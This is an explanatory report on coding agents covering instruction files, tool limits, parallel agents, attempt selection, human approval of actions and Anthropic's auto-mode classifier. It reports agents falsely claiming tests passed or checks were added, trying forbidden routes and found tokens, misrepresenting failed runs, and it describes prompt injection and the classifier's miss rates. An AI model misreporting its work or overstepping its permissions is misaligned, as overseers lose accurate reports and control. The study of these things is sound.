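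Both the model and the harness affected whether an agent asked before guessing. Haiku in Claude Code asked a question in 44.5% of all runs, while DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode. The shop's developer should therefore give the flaky test's exact file and function, and choose an agent that can easily ask questions.

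### Standing instruction files

Many software teams also keep a file of general instructions, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each task. The evidence that such files help agents finish more tasks is weak.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without such files on 438 programming tasks. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 on the other, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

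*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) likewise found no measurable effect. Claude Code solved 55.6% of attempts with a context file and 53.3% without one, while Codex solved 56.9% with one and 58.8% without. But with only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the experiment had little more than an even chance of detecting a 30-percentage-point improvement. Khatri's inspection of near misses is more informative. The agents had mostly chosen a poor design or made a programming error, which no fact about the project would have fixed.

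Findings conflict on whether these files reduce agents' work. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that the median task took 29% less time with such a file, and that agents produced about 20% less text on average. The findings probably differ because some instructions create work while others save it. Gloaguen and colleagues saw agents follow their files faithfully and therefore test and explore more. In one of Khatri's projects, by contrast, the file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about a quarter less time.

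Instruction files are much more useful for choices that tests cannot check. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), the existing code consistently followed one design, but the developers wanted new code to follow another. Agents used the new design in none of 60 runs without guidance, 38 of 60 with only an example in code, and 59 of 60 with a written rule. Nearly all the runs passed the hidden tests, so a reviewer could not have told from the test results which design the agent had chosen.

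A badly worded file can also make an agent perform worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word file and scored their work with tests they could not see. The pass rate of Codex CLI, running a recent OpenAI model, fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

The cause was a conflict between the file's rule to do exactly what the task asked and its rule to require an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. Codex CLI required the key where the task had not mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent one. The file also required agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, so Codex's choice was defensible, but the other three agents read the same words differently. In 11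 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, because it had written them to match its reading.

Results from real projects are also mixed. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) linked instruction files to 6,541 code changes that agents made in 268 projects. The agents followed instructions more often than not, but followed some consistently and others almost never. This split may be exaggerated, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change and could only have a compliance rate of 0% or 100%. Some instructions also can't be checked from the finished code, such as those telling the agent to run a code-quality program.

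### Security and usefulness of tool limits

In AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues attacked agents with prompt injection and measured how often the attack worked and how often the agent still finished the user's task. They tested several defences, including a tool filter. Before reading any outside content, the model picks the tools the user's request requires, and the software withholds the rest. The filter fails when the attack needs only tools the task also needs, as when an agent that must send one email reads a hidden instruction to send another.

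Progent, a 2025 system, addresses this gap with rules about the content of each call, much like Uchibeke's. Such rules are more precise than a list of tools, but someone has to write them correctly.

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) reports a small test of several limits on a later model, GPT-5.1. In a task that required only reading and writing files, the agent often used the shell as well. When Goel restricted it to a list of allowed tools, out-of-scope behaviour fell from 40% of runs to none, and task completion fell from 70% to 60%.

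These two figures illustrate the trade-off but give little indication of its size. Each condition had ten runs, so the loss in usefulness is one failed task. The fall in unsafe behaviour to zero is also unsurprising, because that behaviour was using a tool the task did not need, and the list removed it.

Some limits may not reduce how much work an agent completes. In another of Goel's scenarios, secrets leaked in all ten runs. After Goel removed them from the agent's environment, they leaked in none, and the agent still completed every task. A policy check on scripts had the same effect in a third scenario. A filter meant to remove hostile instructions from files was less effective. It reduced the success rate of attacks only from 90% to 50% and added far more running time than any other measure. The filter had to distinguish hostile text from legitimate text, which is much harder than removing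 a password.

Uchibeke cites two further tests of enforced rules. One system, PCAS, raised compliance with written policies from 48% to 93% across several leading models. The other, ceLLMate, checks the web requests of browser agents. It blocked all 12 simulated injection attacks and slowed the agents by 7 to 15%.

### Limits in words and limits in software

Dhuri also compared written limits with a gate, a program that sat between the agent and a simulated online service and refused forbidden requests. Three agents faced situations that invited them to overstep. In one, the request was refused on the approved route but would have worked on an old route marked "do not use". In another, the agent's own access token had expired, but a more powerful one was in a file the task did not require.

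Agents tried to cross these boundaries in 3 of 45 runs without written rules and in 2 of 45 with them. All five runs used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every attempt. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of another 45 runs that had neither the rules nor the gate.

The experiment did not settle whether the written rules alone would have worked, because a mistake in Dhuri's script meant that the agents with the rules always ran behind the gate in these situations. There was a hint that the rules mattered, but five runs per condition is too few to rely on. In all five runs of one scenario, OpenCode without the rules used a token it had found. With the rules, it tried once, and the gate stopped it.

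The gate worked the same way for every agent, whereas Codex CLI interpreted one line of the file differently from the other three. Software enforcement is therefore better for any limit that can be defined in advance. The earlier experiment, in which hiding forbidden tools worked better than forbidding them in writing, also supports this. But a gate can block only what its author thought to list. It cannot determine which of two working designs the developers would prefer, so written instructions are still necessary for that kind of choice.

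### What laboratory tasks leave out

The tasks in these experiments were short. Huang and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes, Qu and colleagues after five or ten. Dhuri allowed 15 minutes per step, in projects whose main file had at most 123 lines. An agent that works for a day reads far more material and may lose track of an instruction it received early on. Dhuri looked for signs that the rules lost influence over three consecutive steps, but the result was inconclusive.

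Credentials were also mostly fake. Dhuri's test tokens were invented strings, so misusing one could harm nobody. But the test environment accidentally contained real access keys for four AI providers, and one agent printed all four when it listed its environment. No agent used another provider's key, which is mildly reassuring, but the incident shows how easily real keys can end up in a sandbox, even when its designer is studying this risk.

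The experiments probably differ most from real workplaces in how clear ownership is. Qu and colleagues decided beforehand which files were trash, and their method works only where somebody can list the boundaries before the run. Ji and colleagues assigned one correct action to each job. They note that human checks and background knowledge help people in real workplaces identify the right target, which could make mistakes rarer than in the laboratory. But workplaces also have shared folders and old databases with no clear owner. Finding out whether another team still uses one may take several emails, which an agent in a tightly restricted sandbox cannot send.

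## Running many agents at once: the arithmetic and the experiments

The experiments so far tested one agent at a time, but a sandbox is easy to duplicate, so a team that can run one agent can usually run twenty. The team can give each agent a separate task, such as fixing one of twenty flaky tests. It can also give several agents the same task and keep the best result, or have each agent build part of one product.

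Running agents on separate tasks mainly creates a lot of results for people to review. Running repeated attempts at the same task also requires a reliable way to pick the best attempt. When agents build one product together, the parts they produce have to fit, and experiments suggest that current agents have difficulty with this.

### Separate copies and the merge

Agents in separate sandboxes, each with its own copy of the code and its own branch, cannot overwrite each other's work, but their changes have to be merged when they finish. Git compares two branches with the version they started from and automatically combines changes to different lines. If both branches changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide what the result should be. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists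 three further kinds of interference from older research on merging. The combined code may break the programming language's rules, fail to build, or build but behave wrongly.

Wrong behaviour is the hardest to notice. Suppose one of the shop's agents changes the code to store prices in pence instead of pounds, while another adds a £5 discount by subtracting 5 from the price. They edit different files, both branches pass their tests, and Git merges them without a conflict. Customers then get five pence off instead of £5. Only a test of the merged code can catch this.

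The number of possible clashes grows faster than the number of changes. With n changes there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 5 changes make 10 pairs and 40 changes make 780. If 1% of pairs clashed (an illustrative figure), a team would expect about one clash in every ten batches of 5 changes, but about eight in a single batch of 40. Older tools for spotting conflicts early may not cope well with this because, as *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) points out, they were built on the assumption that developers type and review at human speed.

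*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares three ways to combine two agents' work: joining their changes end to end, using Git's ordinary merge, and having a separate model reconcile the changes afterwards. That model could in principle fix the confusion between pounds and pence, but it could also add a mistake that neither agent made, so its output needs testing too.

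### Long tasks and small error rates

The figures in the next few paragraphs are hypothetical. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. A 10-step task then succeeds 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and a 50-step task only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Dividing the 50 steps among five agents saves time but does not make the result more reliable. If the product needs all five parts, all 50 steps still have to go right, and the chance of success is still 36%. Adding a reliable test after every 10 steps, and letting the agent redo a failed part once, raises the chance of success to about 97% for each part and about 84% for the whole task. This is a strong argument for narrow tasks that each have their own test.

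Real agents often notice a mistake and correct it, so the simple calculation overestimates the effect of errors that show up quickly, such as a misspelt command. It is more accurate for errors that stay hidden until the end.

### Several attempts and an imperfect check

Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time. The probability that five independent attempts all fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so at least one is correct about 92% of the time. This makes repeated attempts attractive, but the team still has to find a correct one.

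Suppose 40 of 100 attempts at a task are right, and an automated check passes every right attempt and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 52 attempts pass, made up of the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, so a passing attempt is right 77% of the time. Running more attempts makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't raise the 77%, because new attempts are right and pass the check at the same rates as before.

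*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general formula. If p is the share of attempts that are right, T the share of right answers that pass, and F the share of wrong answers that pass, then a passing attempt is right with probability pT / (pT + (1−p)F). In the example, halving F from 20% to 10% raises this probability from 77% to 87%, while running more attempts would not change it.

Repeating an unreliable check may not help either. The paper gives an example in which an AI checker judges each answer many times and the majority verdict decides. Of the wrong answers, 60% look convincing, and the checker accepts these three times out of four. It accepts the rest one time in twenty. A single verdict therefore passes 47% of wrong answers. A majority of many verdicts reliably rejects the unconvincing ones but also reliably accepts the convincing ones, so it passes 60%. The chance that an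 accepted answer is right falls from 56% to 50%.

### When attempts fail together

The 92% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same model are usually correlated. If the model misunderstands a task once, it may well misunderstand it every time.

In an extreme case, the agent always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the other 60%. Its average success rate is still 40%, but five attempts produce a right answer on only 40% of tasks. Each new attempt at a task the agent can't solve is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check. The table compares the outcomes when a team accepts the first attempt that passes the check from the earlier example.

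| | Right result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 12% | 48% |
| Up to five, independent | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Up to five, same tasks always fail | 40% | 40% | 20% |

In the last row, half of the accepted results are wrong, and with up to twenty attempts about 60% would be. The calculation assumes that the check errs independently on each wrong answer. If the agent made the same mistake every time, the check would give the same verdict, and extra attempts would achieve nothing.

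*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in small programming exercises. Models made repeated attempts until one passed human-written tests, and the researchers penalized code that passed despite hidden bugs. Further attempts soon helped less, then did more harm than good. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where false passes are more common.

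The number of attempts needed to get a pass helps a reviewer judge how likely the pass is to be false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the relation between the two for mathematical problems. If a check passes every right answer and only 2% of wrong ones, about 2% of passes are wrong on a problem where half of all attempts pass, but 39% are wrong on a problem where one attempt in twenty passes. When human experts rechecked answers that had passed, they also found more false passes on problems that took more attempts, and AI judges underestimated how many there were. A pull request that mentions only the final pass omits the number of attempts.

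Results from coding agents show how strong the correlation is. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes eight runs of an agent on each of 500 software repair tasks. A single run solved about 68% of the tasks. All eight runs succeeded on 234 tasks, and all eight failed on 92. If every run had been 68% likely to solve every task, all eight would have succeeded on about 23 tasks, and there would almost certainly have been no task on which all eight failed.

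### Choosing the best attempt

When some attempts are right and others wrong, a selector has to choose among them without knowing which are correct. The simplest method is to vote. According to *EGSS* (2026), voting fails when several attempts arrive at the same plausible but wrong repair. It also fails when correct answers are too rare to win, as they were for many of the mathematics problems in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which took 10,000 samples per problem.

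More elaborate selectors do better. Kozuchi Agent has each run write a repair and tests, then runs every test on every repair. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AI critics to judge each repair separately, then compares the repairs in pairs. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) favours the attempt that agrees most with the others on a measure of how the model processed the task. The table compares their results with those of a perfect selector, which would pick a correct attempt whenever one existed.

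| Study | Single attempt | Selected attempt | Perfect selector | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| *Kozuchi Agent* | about 68% | 75.2% | 81.6% | about 54% |
| *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* | 44.9% | 48.2% | 60.9% | 21% |

The table shows that making several attempts helps much less than it would if the attempts were independent. With a 67% success rate, eight independent attempts would include a correct one more than 99.9% of the time, but the actual figure was 79%. Simple selection rules can also come close to sophisticated ones. In the third study, a selector that used only the length of the repair reached 46.7%, 1.5 percentage points below the proposed method. The table does not show which selector is best, because the studies used different agents.

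A better selector would have made little difference in the first study, because on 89% of the tasks the system failed, none of the attempts was correct. Those tasks needed a better model or a clearer description. In the third study, the selector missed a correct attempt on about one task in eight, so better selection could have helped a good deal.

Using an AI model as the selector adds a risk of correlated errors, because models tend to favour their own output. More capable models may not solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and sometimes increased it.

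*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a model judges an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and comparing the two. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so the judge tends to approve, even when both are wrong.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of this danger from the research group Epoch AI, which tests models on tasks from its own work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra might well have accepted that interpretation. A selector from another company might share fewer of its errors, though models trained on similar text probably still share some. Tests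 that run the code are safer where they exist.

### Agents that cooperate on one product

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same code. For example, both might change the code that saves images, one to make the images editable and the other to add backups. Each agent worked in its own container and saw only its own assignment, but they could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes, with a small model resolving trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation, and ran the tests for both features on the result. There were 652 such tasks, and the researchers had written joint solutions themselves to confirm that the features could coexist.

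Agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks when the work was divided between them. A single agent building both features succeeded about twice as often, so dividing the work caused many of the failures.

In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also added a feature, some decline was inevitable because more features had to work. But if features failed independently, the two-agent result would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four, so coordination probably got worse as well.

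Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps and reduced merge conflicts, but they did not significantly raise the success rate. Of the pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% had a conflict, compared with 51.5% of the other pairs. Agents that avoided conflicts also named more specific files and line numbers. But agreeing on who edits which lines does not ensure that the parts work together. In one case, two agents divided the lines successfully and still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

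Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs closely. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner could not have discovered this because neither agent could access the other's branch. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

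That isolation makes CooperBench harder than most real projects, where developers can look at each other's branches and merge early. The 25% figure is probably out of date, since the models are from 2025. Unverifiable promises are likely to remain a problem for longer, because they come partly from the isolation. Agents could reduce the problem by sending each other the code they have agreed on instead of a description.

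Outside programming, the benefit of using several agents depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four types of team on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. In one type, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In another, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the other two, the agents could talk to each other, and one of these also had a lead agent.

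| Benchmark | Best team against a single agent | Worst team against a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, the average score rose from 0.349 with one agent to 0.631 with a team under a lead agent, a relative gain of 81%. An analyst's question often divides naturally, because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. But crafting a wall in Minecraft takes only three steps, and each depends on the one before. The teams still split the task, with one agent looking up the recipe and another checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

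The researchers gave every team the same total budget as the single agent, so each agent in a team could do less. This makes the comparison fair, but it understates what a company could gain by paying for more computing. The two programming benchmarks also used only 20 tasks each, so the small losses in software repair are weak evidence that teams are worse at it.

Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a lead agent. These figures need care when quoted because they estimate the extra work caused by failed coordination, based on the text the agents produced. The share of tasks that failed rose far less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The paper also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Models have improved considerably since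 then, so more tasks are now probably above that threshold.

Better organisation can prevent some of the waste. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) tested a shared log in which agents claim tasks before they start. When agents used both claims and a shared record of each task's state, the share of completed work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and the agents finished more than three times as many distinct tasks per round. Claims alone did not prevent the repetition, presumably because a claim ends when the work does, so the next agent sees the finished task as unclaimed.

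Adding more agents also seems to become inefficient past a certain point. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents developed applications, and token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose beyond that. The title refers to an old observation that adding human programmers to a late project can delay it further. The study measured token use, however, so eight agents may not produce the best software.

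### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In the most ambitious of these experiments, no human managed the agents' work from day to day. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into processor instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, they produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used.

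Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, in its own container without internet access. The agents had no leader and did not message each other. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' latest changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and removed its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. In CooperBench, by contrast, the agents never saw each other's code, and software merged it after they had stopped. This difference and the newer model probably help explain why the compiler project went better.

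The parallel work went well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. It broke down when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, a single enormous task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this by splitting the kernel's files between two compilers. GCC, an established compiler, compiled a randomly chosen majority of them, and Claude's compiler handled the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in Claude's share. If it failed, the agents could narrow the search by giving more of those files back to GCC. Different agents could then look for different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were combined, and finding them required another method.

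Most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests and the agents' environment. The tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automated checks. These helped, but the problem returned when Carlini tried to remove the compiler's last limitations.

The compiler's limitations are considerable. It relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, its assembler and linker (the tools that complete the final program) were still unreliable, and its programs run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* reports that Lattner compared it to a "competent textbook implementation" that a strong undergraduate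 team might write.

The project shows that a group of agents can build a large, complicated product, but not that sixteen agents do it better than one, because Carlini did not compare them with a single agent on the same budget. A C compiler is also an unusually favourable case, because its correct behaviour is well defined, large test suites already existed, and GCC could supply a known good answer for almost any input. A company that wants agents to build a new booking system has none of these advantages.

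### How much work reaches the reviewer

Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software that they had never checked themselves. If people do check everything, their time soon limits how much they can release. Suppose that 20 agents each finish two changes a day. At 20 minutes per review, the 40 changes take over 13 hours to check. If the team can spare six hours a day, it can review 18 changes. The other 22 wait, and after five days there are 110 in the queue. Each one also becomes harder to merge as the main code is updated.

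Suppose also that 5% of the changes are seriously flawed and that reviewers catch 60% of those. On average, two of the 40 changes each day are seriously flawed and 0.8 get through, or about four in a working week. Reviewers could check all 40 in six hours by spending nine minutes on each, but if they then caught only 40% of the serious flaws, 1.2 a day would get through.

The 20-minute estimate may be too low for open-ended work, where the reviewer also has to correct the result. In the October tests by Hong and colleagues, the best models met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including two newer ones, and again none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Repeated attempts could also multiply the work. If a person has to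 compare five attempts at each of the 40 tasks, the review takes almost 67 hours a day, so repeated attempts make sense only when software does most of the selection.

A second reviewer who independently caught 60% of the remaining flaws would cut the number that get through from 0.8 a day to about 0.3, but would double the review time to nearly 27 hours. Better automated checks that halved the number of flawed changes would cut the number of flaws that get through to 0.4 a day with no extra review time. The estimate for the second reviewer is probably more optimistic, because people's errors are also correlated, and a colleague would often miss the same flaws as the first experienced developer.

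## Experiments and usage records on approving an agent's actions

When reviewers have too little time to check finished work, a team could have someone approve each action before it runs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats this as separate from code review, because an action may have effects that never appear in the code. A permission prompt could be a person's only chance to stop an agent from emptying a database table or sending out a secret key, but it works only if that person notices a dangerous request among many harmless ones.

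### Approval rates in daily use

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

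Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may be true, but the rate depends on the agent as well as the user. Suppose a user should refuse a share d of requests, and actually refuses a share c of those and a share f of the rest. The user then refuses dc + (1−d)f of all requests.

A careful reviewer can have a higher approval rate than a careless one. If one request in 200 is bad, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.5% of requests, while a user who read nothing and refused 3% at random would approve 97%. Bad requests may well be this rare. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions customers' agents took through its API were irreversible. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, since users could have become less careful or the agent could have made fewer bad requests.

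Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a developer can reject a safe plan because another design would be better, while a request to run the tests gives little reason to object. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't measure how much attention people lose when they answer prompts.

Other research gives reasons to suspect approval fatigue but doesn't measure how common it is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, and that tools should not treat them as a sign of trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run automatically because reviewing them could mean hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt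 showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The study covered only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often approval prevents damage.

A more direct test is to plant a bad request and see whether anyone refuses it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, with software blocking the planted action before it can do harm. It also recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

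### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic ran a test of this kind through a research vendor, which paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

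The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, Anthropic's classifier, a model that determines whether an action may run, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that they refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
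| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier, because they caught only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue so far, but Anthropic does not report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly people who click quickly, some of the decline would be due to that rather than to fatigue.

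With more than a thousand testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The design adds more uncertainty. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted file and probably little idea which files mattered. A developer at the shop would recognise the name of the live order database. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was watching and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made refusal easier.

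Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether people become more careful after a near miss. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so the comparison covers only wrongly approved commands, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. Independent researchers should repeat the study, but the gap is so large that correcting for moderate bias would not close it. If developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still catch only 41%.

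### Requests in plain language

People did considerably better in an experiment with simpler requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far.

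This is consistent with the 13.6%, because the tasks were very different. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action instead of shell commands, and well over a third of the actions were unrequested. The session took about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue. A reasonable person might also welcome some of the unrequested actions. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

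In a second group, a model screened the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but the participants approved 46% of them. Automatic screening can therefore catch every problem and still prevent only about half of them when a person makes the final decision.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions waited until the assistant asked for approval. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that judged every action, but participants in all three groups felt equally in control.

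The rules may not have caused people to approve more. Participants in the third group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, and people who choose "ask" may be more willing to approve. Still, many didn't keep to their earlier preferences. Before the simulation, participants had judged some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant in the third group had answered "never" for an action but later received a request to approve it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

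### Automatic approval and interruptions

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, which drew on records of Claude Code sessions, suggests that users adopt this approach more as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

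Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every action can stop Claude by refusing one, while people who let it run have to interrupt it. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction, and the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

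The size of the change is also open to interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but even experienced users left about 91% of turns alone. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code turns. It also found that Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted, which is the opposite of what Anthropic had found.

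It is unclear how much of this supervision is about safety. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reasons were to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) and to stop Claude when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users also stopped it because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of these categories is specifically about preventing damage, although some corrections may have prevented some.

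Interruptions also come too late for many dangerous actions. A command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it.

### A classifier in place of the person

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, the classifier answers most permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that this now applies to every plan. Codex and the coding tool Cursor also have automatic reviewers. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for Cursor's reviewer, that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

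According to Anthropic's March post, some actions skip the classifier in auto mode. Claude may search and read files freely, and it may edit files inside the project because the developer can restore them with Git. The user's narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code. The classifier generally checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

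The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Suppose the shop's agent decides to delete a test database and writes that nobody else uses it. The classifier receives only a request to fix a flaky test and a command to delete a database, so the agent's claim can't influence its decision. Withholding tool results also keeps most injected instructions from reaching the classifier. However, the classifier can't check whether the agent had a good reason for the deletion, such as having just confirmed that the database was disposable.

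The model decides in two stages whether to block an action. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons through the case before making a final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

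| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage causes more misses but far fewer false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them, along with about 850 harmless calls. Both stages together would stop about eight dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones. Few users would tolerate 850 false alarms, and many would probably switch the system off.

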